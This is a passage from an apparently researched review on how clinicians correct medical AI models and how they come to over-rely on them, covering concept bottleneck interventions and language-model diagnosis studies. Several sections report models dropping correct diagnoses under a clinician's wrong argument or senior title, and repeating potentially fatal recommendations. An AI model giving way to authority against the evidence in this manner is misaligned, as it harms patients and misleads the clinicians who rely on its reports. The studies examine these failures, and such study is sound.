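Even perfect agreement with those measurements wouldn't determine the response category. When Tarek and colleagues applied the RANO thresholds directly to the reference values, macro F1 was only 0.346. The rules missed 41% of the progressions and all 26 complete responses. The experts who labelled the scans may also have considered steroid treatment, the patient's condition and disease too diffuse to measure. This is a reason to use a learned classifier as the last step, but it also limits how much correcting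 a volume can improve the classification.

The evidence for TRACE's design comes from only the highest-scoring of the five groups. In that group, removing the penalty for disagreement lowered macro F1 from 0.696 to 0.354, and making the network learn the changes and flags instead of calculating them lowered it to 0.321. But the full model scored only 0.359 in another group, so the benefit could be much smaller elsewhere. The scores were also for uncorrected predictions, so they don't show that either feature makes corrections work better.

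### Choosing what to check

A clinician will rarely have time to check 18 concepts for every pair of scans. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a rule for choosing. It gives each unchecked concept a score:

score = αU + βE − γq

U is the model's uncertainty about the concept, E is the expected effect of the answer on the prediction, and q is the cost of getting the answer. The software scales all three from 0 to 1 and tunes the weights α, β and γ on separate data. It asks about the concept with the highest score, updates the prediction and rescores the remaining concepts. Unlike SepsisLab's ranking of missing tests, this rule takes cost into account.

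For chest X-rays, Chauhan and colleagues set costs of 1, 3 and 10 for findings that were very easy, moderately difficult and very difficult to judge. This example uses invented values for U and E, with all three weights at 1:

| Finding | U | E | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device in the chest | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Subtle finding that needs a radiologist | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

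The software would ask about the heart first, even though the subtle finding is more uncertain and matters more.

The paper's formula for E is flawed because it averages the predictions for each possible answer before comparing the average with the current prediction, so opposite changes can cancel. Suppose a finding is equally likely to be present or absent, and the predicted risk is 40% now, 60% if the finding is present and 20% if it is absent. The average is still 40%, so E is 0, although either answer would change the risk by 20 percentage points. Averaging the sizes of the changes would avoid this.

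The rule nevertheless did better than a fixed order on chest and knee X-rays. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 5–10% over competing methods after five answers, while its results section reports 20–25% over any fixed order. All the answers came from existing labels, and no clinician took part. An idealised method that used the true outcome to choose each question did even better, but some answers still made its predictions less accurate.

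A more careful choice takes more computing, because the software must rerun parts of the model for each possible answer. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) points out that, in realistic settings, an expert's time will be far more expensive than another run of the model. The extra computing is therefore usually worthwhile for hospitals.

Scoring concepts one at a time works poorly for linked measurements. In the tumour example, correcting either volume alone makes the estimated change worse, so a rule that tested them separately would rank both near the bottom. The TRACE experiment's ranking has this weakness. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) instead rank combinations of up to three concepts, using small decision trees that imitate the model's final step. On bird photographs with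 altered backgrounds, correcting seven combinations made their model as accurate as a linear model was after 30 corrections. They haven't tried the method on patients.

For TRACE, it makes sense to check volumes in pairs, and the pairs near a threshold are most worth checking. If the model estimates 10 and 13.8 cm³, a rise of 38%, a small error could change the flag. If it estimates 10 and 25 cm³, the rise would still be about 105% even if the first volume were 10% too low and the second 10% too high. Skirzyński and colleagues used a similar principle with their cartoon robots, correcting the concepts whose values were most likely to change the prediction. TRACE gives no margin of error for its volumes, so its developers would need to add one before software could choose well which pairs to check.

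### Updating linked findings together

TRACE's formulas update the change and the flags when a radiologist corrects a volume, but not the other measurements. If a radiologist raises the second volume from 12.5 to 15 cm³, the product of the diameters should rise by about 13% for a tumour of the same shape. TRACE leaves the product unchanged, so the classifier receives two inconsistent sizes.

Some newer models update related concepts automatically. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) presents one that learns which combinations of image, concepts and outcome tend to occur together. After a clinician corrects some concepts, the model recalculates the probabilities of the other concepts and the outcome.

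A simpler calculation shows how this could help with the two tumour volumes. Suppose that the errors in their logarithms are equally large on average and have a correlation of ρ. When the radiologist raises the second volume by 20%, the software multiplies the first by 1.2^ρ:

- If ρ is 0, the first volume stays at 10 cm³. The change is +50% and the false flag appears.
- If ρ is 0.5, it rises to about 11.0 cm³. The change is +37% and the flag stays off.
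- If ρ is 0.9, it rises to about 11.8 cm³. The change is +27%, close to the true 25%.

But the same update could hide real progression. If the first volume was 10 cm³ and only the second estimate was wrong, the tumour has grown by 50%, but with ρ at 0.9 the software would report growth of only 27%. An automatic update is a guess based on other patients, so the screen should show which values the clinician entered and which the software changed.

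Intensive-care models have linked concepts too. Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, used records from 1,953 patients to identify acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Their model's concepts include a patient's worst organ-failure score over the whole stay, the average score, and the worst score in the first 24 hours. One false measurement on the first day could distort all three. Narain and colleagues report that correcting selected concepts fixed the diagnosis for some misclassified patients. The model uses the whole stay, including the discharge summary, so it makes no later predictions that a correction could affect.

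### Do corrections improve predictions at later visits?

In *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) propose models that calculate each concept at the next time step from the concepts at earlier steps, so correcting a concept at time t would update all the later estimates. The correction would then last, unlike a correction to Kumar and colleagues' organ scores, which the model infers afresh every hour. De Felice and colleagues add that training must also compare the later concept values with reference values, because otherwise their meaning can drift. This is a position paper and doesn't test any of these claims.

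The closest experiment on repeated predictions comes from engineering. In *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Forest, Rombach and Fink (2024) predicted how many more cycles simulated aircraft engines could run before they failed. The concepts were faults in four engine parts. When a model predicted a fault, a simulated inspection checked the part. If the fault was real, the software set that concept to 1 for the current cycle and every later one, so the correction lasted without the model storing it.

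The typical error fell by 3–4% in two models, from 6.65 to 6.39 cycles and from 6.15 to 5.96. In two others it rose, from 12.50 to 13.59 and from 8.08 to 10.87. The models that improved could pass on extra information about engine wear, while the other two had only the four fault values. Keeping a correction indefinitely is also safer for a worn turbine, which doesn't recover by itself, than for a patient's kidney score.

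Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no clinical study that corrects an input at one visit and scores the predictions at later visits. The searches didn't cover PubMed or the wider web, so such a study may exist. Two papers study related changes. *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories* (2025) generates patient trajectories under chosen conditions, so its edits are hypothetical changes, not corrections of errors. *Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework* (2024) gives a forecasting model the wrong time and then restores the right one inside the network. This brought the forecasts almost back to normal when the time concept was in one type of layer, but made some of them worse when it was in another.

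TRACE doesn't fill the gap. Correcting the first scan's volume changes an assessment at the second visit, but the model makes that assessment only once both scans are available, and it carries no patient state forward to a third visit. Tarek and colleagues also don't report the effect of correcting first scans separately from that of correcting second scans.

Their dataset could support a more direct test, because the patients had an average of 4.8 visits. Researchers could correct a tumour's volume on the second scan, reuse that figure when comparing the second scan with the third, and score the later assessment. Radiologists would need to measure the tumours, because any error in the automatic outlines would carry forward into the later comparison.

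## Correcting a language model during a diagnosis

When someone corrects a tumour volume in TRACE, a fixed formula updates the percentage change. A language model instead generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the context, which contains the chart, the user's messages and everything the model has already written. A clinician's correction is added to that context and can influence everything the model writes next, but the error stays in the context too, as with any appended correction.

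Suppose a doctor has been discussing the pneumonia patient with a language model. By 17:30 the context contains the false lactate of 6.1 and several paragraphs explaining why sepsis is likely. The doctor then writes that the lactate was a typing error. The false value had raised the patient's risk of sepsis from 4% to 19%, which multiplies the odds by about 5.6, so correcting the error means dividing the odds by 5.6. The language model doesn't store this factor. To revise its answer properly, it must identify which of its earlier sentences depended on the lactate, and it may fail to do so.

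### Old conclusions in the context

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, using two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models on writing, planning and coding tasks. In their example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review" and then explains that the review is an engineering post-mortem, not a board meeting. The model adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone of a board paper.

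The order of the messages mattered even when the information was the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that models may give more weight to recent text, which could explain part of the gap. Traces of the abandoned interpretation were most common in code, where an early assumption can shape the whole program. A diagnosis may be similar, because an early suspicion determines which questions and tests come next.

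More recent models also repeat answers that new evidence has ruled out. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), which used questions about videos, 14 open models did this 29% to 65% of the time, and four leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, did it 15% to 29% of the time. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) cites earlier research that attributed such failures more to conflicts between turns than to the length of the conversation.

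Asking the model to disregard its old answers does not reliably work. In *The Cost of Conversation*, that instruction lowered one model's accuracy from 58.0% to 54.7%. Lin and colleagues had more success explicitly cancelling the earlier interpretation, which reduced the traces it left. The safest method is probably to open a new conversation with the corrected chart. Like a rerun, this removes both the false lactate and the paragraphs that relied on it.

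### Editing the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A doctor could edit a wrong step and let the model continue from there, but this helps only if the answer depends on the written steps.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, found little sign that it does. They gave medical exam questions to 14 models, then deleted, altered or reordered steps in the reasoning, inserted a neutral sentence, or cut the reasoning off halfway. For 11 of the models, these edits changed average accuracy by no more than 1.6 percentage points. (Some individual answers may have changed in both directions and cancelled out.)

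They also edited the questions. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 still reasoned about the acute form and chose the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could examine, 72.9% of such edits neither appeared in the reasoning nor changed the answer. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of the edits and found the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of them, so keeping the answer was usually reasonable, although a doctor reading the reasoning would not have seen the new fact mentioned.

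These results are weak evidence of what a real correction would do. Most of the models were small, and all date from 2023 to 2025. Most of the edits damaged the reasoning rather than repairing it, and the question stayed in the context, so a model could ignore the damaged steps and answer from the question.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested corrections in *NeRD*. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from 2025, to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions. Before each diagnosis, the model writes a short rationale that lists the findings that are present, then the relevant ones that are absent. The researchers corrected the rationale by replacing every wrong finding with the dataset's annotation, then put it into the prompt and had the model write a new diagnosis. They compared this with correcting a concept bottleneck model.

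| | NeRD | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases corrected | 73 | 82 |
| Average corrections per case | 2.26 | 6.56 |
| Accuracy before | 80.76% | 78.99% |
| Accuracy after | 85.82% | 83.04% |
| Diagnoses that became correct | 20 | 16 |

The last row is calculated from the others. NeRD's accuracy figures cover all 395 test images, of which NeRD diagnosed 319 correctly before the corrections and 339 after. The corrections therefore fixed 20 of the 73 edited cases, or 27%. The other 53 diagnoses stayed wrong even though every finding in the rationale now matched the annotations.

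Yang and colleagues corrected only cases that the model had misdiagnosed, so accuracy could not have fallen in this experiment. A clinician doesn't know in advance which cases those are. About 23% of the findings in NeRD's rationales were wrong. That is far more findings than the 165 they corrected, so many correct diagnoses must also have come with wrong findings. Correcting those findings might have made some of the diagnoses wrong.

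NeRD needed fewer corrections partly because its rationales mention only about six findings, while the bottleneck model has 28 concept values. Some of those values are alternatives, so changing a pigment network from "typical" to "atypical" can count as two corrections. The corrections came from existing annotations, although Yang and colleagues call the work an expert-in-the-loop study. Experts took part only in a separate test of whether the rationales were plausible.

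### Giving the model a clinician's opinion

NeRD's corrections replaced findings, but in most other experiments the clinician's message contains an opinion about the diagnosis and no new facts about the patient. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, March 2026) is the largest of these experiments. It tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Several models were run with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 21 configurations. The models were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 from 2024, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3 from 2025. Newer models may behave differently.

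Each model listed its likely diagnoses and recommended next steps under three conditions, with 20 runs per case in each:

- The model received only the case.
- The model also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and sensible next steps.
- The model received the same list without the right diagnosis, and with next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

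The model's instructions were to analyse the case independently and not to copy the clinician. With the expert text, the right diagnosis appeared in the model's list more often in all 21 configurations, by 20.4 percentage points on average. With the misleading text, it appeared 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations.

The expert text contained the answer, so the 20.4 points combine any improvement in reasoning with repetition. A program that printed the clinician's list would score 100% with the expert text and 0% with the misleading text. Repetition was common. The share of runs in which the model and the expert listed at least three of the same diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. Lopez and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects.

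The misleading text omitted the right diagnosis but didn't argue against it, so a model could still add it. These averages therefore don't show that good advice has four times the effect of bad advice.

The averages also don't show how widely the effect varied between models. With the misleading text, GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Llama 3.3 lost 17.2, but Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 with the higher reasoning settings. More reasoning did not consistently help Claude Sonnet 4.5.

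A smaller experiment used lists of diagnoses that 28 clinicians had written for six other cases as their own assessments, not as corrections to a model. Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 25 lists that lacked the right diagnosis, which covered five of the cases. The share of runs that included the right diagnosis fell from 90.0% to 2.2% in one case and from 100% to 77.5% in another, and stayed at 100% in the other three. The effect of a flawed opinion evidently depends heavily on the case.

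### Repeating harmful advice

Clinicians rated the next steps in the misleading text for potential harm and judged that 246 could have harmed the patient. Going by the percentages, 27 of these were in the worst category, where the likely result was death. GPT-4o repeated 21 of the 27 in at least one of its 20 runs. Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated three.

Some of this repetition may be coincidence, because a model can recommend a harmful step without seeing the misleading text. The text increased the overlap between Gemini 3 Pro's recommendations and the harmful steps by about half a percentage point at most, compared with 34 points for GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro would probably have suggested most of its harmful steps anyway.

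Lopez and colleagues tested a filter that runs the model 20 times and keeps only the steps that appear in more than half of the runs. Averaged over all configurations, the share of potentially fatal steps that got through fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. The filter also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps in the expert text.

That comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because the 32.1% counts every step that appeared even once in 20 runs, and a doctor would normally run the model only once. The filter removes occasional errors but always shows frequent ones. If a harmful step appears in two of the 20 runs, filtering lowers the doctor's chance of seeing it from 10% to zero. If it appears in 12, filtering raises her chance from 60% to 100%. The filter still let through about 30% of the potentially fatal steps with GPT-4o and a third with Llama 3.3.

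Another remedy was to describe the clinician as inexperienced, or to add a statement that she wasn't confident in her reasoning. Lopez and colleagues tried both on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. These prompts recovered most or all of the diagnoses that the models had missed because of the misleading text, without reducing the gain from the expert text. The models also repeated far fewer mildly and moderately harmful steps with these prompts. The benefit was unreliable for potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of them without the prompts and between 37.0% and 51.9% with them.

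A hospital could easily add such a statement to every message. But Lopez and colleagues tested it only on opinions supplied along with the case. They didn't test whether a model would still accept a true correction, such as the right value for a mistyped lactate, from a doctor the prompt had described as unsure.

### When the clinician and the model disagree

In a further experiment, each model gave a final diagnosis, and a scripted clinician then argued against it. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right. The table shows how often the model switched to the clinician's diagnosis.

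| Model | Wrong answer changed to right | Right answer changed to wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 99.6% | 50% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 44% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 35% |
| GPT-5, most reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 19% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 36% |

The last column is a calculation from the other two. Let c be the chance that the model accepts a right argument and s the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the clinician is right in a share r of disagreements and the model is right in the rest, arguing makes the model more accurate only when

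r · c > (1 − r) · s, or r > s/(c + s)

Arguing with GPT-4o helps only if the clinician is right at least about half the time. After the argument, GPT-4o's final answer is almost always the clinician's own, so its agreement is not evidence that she is right.

Whether a model benefits from resisting arguments depends on how often the clinician is right. If the clinician is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, GPT-4o would be right in about 81 after the arguments, and GPT-5 with the most reasoning in only about 40. If the clinician is right in just 20, GPT-4o would be right in about 22 and GPT-5 in about 80. More reasoning made GPT-5 resist good and bad arguments alike, so a hospital that used it to guard against mistaken doctors would also make the model harder to correct when the doctors are right.

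Supporting a wrong argument with reasons had opposite effects on two models. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a right diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the argument included reasons and in 16.5% when it didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking did so in 42.9% of runs when the argument included reasons and in 73.9% when it didn't. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine stated reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as authoritative.

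A clinician's title can influence a model as much as the argument does. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models the same wrong diagnosis, attributed either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours without medical training. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, changed from a right diagnosis to a wrong one in 30.9% of 1,035 cases when the advice was attributed to clinicians, and in 1.2% when it was attributed to neighbours. The two prompts also differed in other wording. When Fang and colleagues changed only the source in a test of GPT-5-mini, the gap was smaller but remained, with accuracy at 64.9% after the clinicians' advice and 71.8% after the neighbours'.

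They also described panels of five clinicians who disagreed. Med42-8B, a small medical model, was right in 20.1% of cases when one of the five supported the right diagnosis and in 91.6% when four did, though the medical facts were identical. Independent opinions are evidence, so a model can reasonably give some weight to the number of supporters, but this one had no way to check that the clinicians existed.

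Seniority had a similar effect in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o gave up 16.2% of its correct diagnoses after three rounds in which the user only asked it to check its answer, and 96.2% when the user was a "Chief of Medicine" who disagreed. Additional training on examples of resisting pressure nearly eliminated such changes in the models that received it. This training could also make a model reject true corrections, so Xiao and colleagues separately tested whether models revise wrong diagnoses when the user provides valid evidence.

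### Choosing when to correct

Models that change their diagnosis when challenged often do so at the first objection. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tracked models through three objections from a simulated patient, and 70.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's changes to its leading diagnosis came at the first. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that repeated suggestions made models less likely to keep their first answer and less able to recognise a correct hypothesis. A model may therefore respond less well to a doctor's correct diagnosis if the doctor has already suggested several wrong ones.

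Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, a different team from the one that modelled brain tumours, tried to find the best moment for a correction. They simulated consultations in which copies of GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, played every part. The doctor questioned the patient for ten turns and could then consult a specialist for up to five. After each turn, the doctor stated its best diagnosis. The software converted each diagnosis into a list of numbers and compared it with the previous one:

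similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two lists, and identical diagnoses score 1. Turns that scored below 0.5462, the lowest 10% of all turns, counted as "fault points", where the diagnosis was unstable. Fault points were common at turns 2, 3 and 11, early in each of the two conversations.

No clinicians took part. Another copy of GPT-4.1, which had access to the right diagnosis, wrote messages that were sent to the model playing the doctor at the fault points. In one case, where the diagnosis was an epidermoid cyst, it told the doctor to consider dermatology, particularly skin cysts.

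The results come from several sets of cases with different baselines. Without any messages, the doctor was right in 58% of all 214 cases and in 50% of a set of 50 cases. In the set of 50, a correct message raised accuracy to 56%, or to 60% if it included reasons, which was the largest gain (five cases). A wrong message lowered accuracy to 48%, with or without reasons.

Baseline accuracy was 60% in 25 cases with fault points in both conversations. The table shows accuracy by when the doctor received the messages.

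| Message | With the patient | With the specialist | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| Correct, with reasons | 64% | 52% | 60% |
| Wrong | 32% | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong, with reasons | 32% | 48% | 36% |

Each case counts for four percentage points, so the best result is a gain of four cases and the worst is a loss of seven. Wrong messages did the most damage while the doctor was questioning the patient, perhaps because they affected what the doctor asked next. Correct messages did not consistently help most at any one stage.

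The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 40% and losses of up to 6%, which doesn't match this table. The 6% appears to come from the set of 50, where an overconfident wrong message lowered accuracy from 50% to 44%, but accuracy fell by 28 points in the set of 25. The 40% seems to come from a comparison of one, two and three messages, where accuracy rose from a baseline of 19.0% to 60%. Liu and colleagues say that comparison covered 25 cases, but 19.0% of 25 isn't a whole number. A baseline of 19.0% is four out of 21, which matches the baseline of another set, so the 40% gain is not reliable.

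The single-message figures in that comparison can't come from 25 cases either, so only the results for two and three messages can be compared. With a third message, accuracy rose from 48% to 56% when the messages were correct and fell from 44% to 36% when they were wrong, a difference of two cases each way. When the messages included reasons, accuracy rose with a third message whether they were correct (48% to 60%) or wrong (32% to 36%). These differences are too small to show how many times a clinician should repeat a correction.

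The experiments also don't establish that fault points are the best time to intervene. In a separate test on 1,061 scenarios, the doctor always received the message between the two conversations. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 30.2% when the message gave the correct specialty with reasons, and to 29.7% when it gave a wrong specialty with reasons, so much of the gain may have come from receiving any message. These results can't be compared directly with those from the fault-point experiments because the cases and messages differed. A fair test would send the same message at a stable turn and at an unstable one in the same case. Even if fault points did better in that test, intervening only there would miss one of the errors that most need correcting, a wrong diagnosis that the model reaches on the first turn and never changes.

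## How clinicians use these controls, and when they over-rely on the model

Software made nearly all the corrections in the experiments so far. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first studies in which people worked on a task with a concept bottleneck model and could correct it.

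In the first study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model inferred 22 findings, such as "plaque" and "scale", and then predicted whether the growth was malignant. Each finding had a slider from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the predicted diagnosis updated as soon as a clinician moved a slider. Without any slider changes, the model was right about seven of the ten photographs.

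Seven of the twelve clinicians moved a slider at least once. They made 93 changes across about 32 of the 120 diagnoses, and two clinicians made nearly 60 of those changes. Furby and colleagues counted a change as correcting an error if the clinician moved that finding only once, to a value close to 0 or 1 (48 changes). They counted the other 45 changes as exploring how the model worked.

Many of the 45 were probably what-if edits. But a clinician who is 70% sure of a finding might set it to 0.7 as a real correction, so software couldn't reliably tell from the slider alone which changes to keep.

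### Better findings, but not better diagnoses

The clinicians' changes generally maintained or improved both the precision of the findings (the share marked as present that really were) and their recall (the share really present that the model marked). But the changes generally didn't improve the model's diagnoses. After one to three changes, diagnostic accuracy was close to what it had been without any, and only 14 of the 93 changes altered the predicted diagnosis.

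Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted different findings from the ones the clinicians cared about. That is plausible, but leakage or a final predictor trained on few values near 0 and 1 could produce the same pattern, and they didn't test for either.

Team accuracy, the share of the clinicians' own final diagnoses that were right, was 78.6% (55 of 70) for the seven clinicians who made changes and 78.0% (39 of 50) for the five who made none (p = 0.46). One more right answer among the five would have reversed the order. The clinicians also chose whether to use the sliders, and those who did may have differed in skill or interest from those who didn't. Nobody worked without the model, so the study can't show whether it helped.

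Half the clinicians also had heat maps showing which parts of the photograph had influenced the model. These clinicians made only 11 of the 93 changes. They answered correctly 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the others, a difference of four answers (p = 0.09).

Corrections looked more useful in the second study, in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model's advice. The findings were facts such as the total of the player's cards. Some players had a model that recommended the right move about 99% of the time, and others had a deliberately weakened one that was right about 81% of the time. Twenty-three of the 52 players who could correct their model did so.

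| Players able to make corrections, no heat maps | Made corrections | Made none |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened model | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| Accurate model | 83.8% | 86.6% |

The percentages are the shares of moves that were correct. Making corrections was associated with better play only when the model had many mistakes to fix, and the overall difference between people who made corrections and people who didn't was not statistically significant. Corrections are also much easier in blackjack than in dermatology. Anyone can see that the model has misread a seven, and the cards determine the best move, whereas dermatologists can disagree about whether a skin lesion looks scaly.

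Some of the benefit may come just from seeing the findings. Players who could see them but not change them made the right move more often than players who received only the advice (91.0% vs. 84.6% with the accurate model, and 81.4% vs. 78.1% with the weakened one).

### Inspecting a model and supplying its findings

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, a sequential predictor that let clinicians inspect values but not change them. It recalculates a patient's risk at every visit, predicting death within a year for people on long-term dialysis and premature birth for women carrying more than one baby. Clinicians can follow the risk over time, click on a measurement to see its history, and read a summary written by a language model. Zhu and colleagues plan to add what-if edits.

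Sixteen clinicians each assessed five patients with AICare and five from a plain display of the same kind of records. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy for the eight who worked in one hospital's kidney department:

| Group | Without AICare | With AICare |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Five seniors | 56.0% | 80.0% |
| Three juniors | 73.3% | 60.0% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the juniors' fall amounts to two answers out of 15. The labels are also doubtful, because Zhu and colleagues define juniors as having up to five years' experience but list only one such participant in that department.

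Across all 16 clinicians, confidence rose significantly, from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale (p = 0.018). Zhu and colleagues attribute this to being able to check the model's evidence. Over-reliance would also produce higher confidence without clearly better accuracy, and the study is too small to tell which explanation is right. In screen recordings of 12 participants, seniors inspected points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for juniors, but only three of the 12 were juniors.

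One senior doctor using AICare noticed that its written summary listed digestive disease as a risk even though the recorded value was zero. She had no way to correct the error, and she said a doctor couldn't trust a conclusion that contradicted common sense.

*A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave radiologists more influence. Its model, IBUS, calculates the probability of cancer from an ultrasound image and the radiologist's description of the lesion, including its shape and margin. The radiologist enters this description before the prediction appears, so she supplies the findings rather than correcting ones the model inferred.

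Eight radiologists, four junior and four senior, assessed 300 cases alone and then again with IBUS more than two weeks later. Sensitivity, the share of cancers they identified, rose from 67.9% to 74.0%. Specificity, the share of harmless lesions they recognised as harmless, barely changed, from 83.0% to 83.6%. Two of the juniors gained most, with sensitivity rising from 56.4% to 71.8% for one and from 57.7% to 70.5% for the other. Part of the improvement could come from practice, since no group read the cases twice without IBUS, or from the effort of describing each lesion, which the radiologists had to do only in the second round.

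With IBUS, the radiologists changed 237 of their 2,400 risk grades. By the paper's separate counts, 175 changes were in the right direction (151 cancers moved to a higher grade and 24 harmless lesions to a lower one) and 62, about a quarter, were in the wrong direction. (The text gives 175 as the number of upgraded cancers alone, but the four categories would then add up to 261, not 237.) The main results don't separate cases where IBUS was right from cases where it was wrong, so they don't show how many of the 62 wrong changes were due to bad advice.

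A clinician can come to over-rely on a model in at least three ways:

- She misses an error that the model doesn't flag.
- She trusts an output more because she has adjusted it herself.
- She enters a mistaken belief, and the model's output then appears to confirm it.

Researchers have tested the first directly by giving clinicians wrong advice. The evidence for the other two is much thinner.

### Missing an error in the advice

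The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested risk grade that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms. They were wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right grade.

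| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The review points out that the setting was artificial. The figures also compare results with right and wrong suggestions, without a baseline of no suggestion, so some of the errors might have happened even without a wrong suggestion.

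Whether such advice is worth having depends on how often it is right. Suppose a clinician is right in a share n of cases alone, c when the advice is right and w when it is wrong. If the advice is right in a share p of cases, it improves her accuracy only when

p · c + (1 − p) · w > n, or p > (n − w)/(c − w)

If the inexperienced radiologists were right 65% of the time on their own, the suggestions would need to be right about 75% of the time for them to match that accuracy when using the suggestions. If the very experienced radiologists were right 75% of the time on their own, the suggestions would need to be right about 80% of the time (both baseline figures are invented). Wrong suggestions reduce the very experienced radiologists' accuracy less, but right ones also improve it less.

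The more a clinician relies on a model, the more their performance depends on whether the model is right. This may be why junior clinicians do badly in some studies and well in others. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* identifies young pathologists as the group most vulnerable to over-reliance, while two of the junior radiologists using IBUS made large gains.

Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline. Wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline. Right advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as likely, which must refer to the odds unless the baseline was below 10%. If the baseline was 50%, multiplying the odds by ten would raise accuracy to about 91%.

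NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a recent trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult the language model GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group consulted the model, and the group with the flawed suggestions did significantly worse, so the course evidently didn't protect them fully. No group worked without AI, so the trial didn't measure how much harm the flawed suggestions did compared with working alone.

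Deliberate errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's real ones, so *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) used a working model's own estimates. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) likewise kept GPT-4's natural mistakes in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of advice.

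| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 points |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% | 2.5 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The ranges in the third column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right or wrong. More radiologists followed the diagnosis when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

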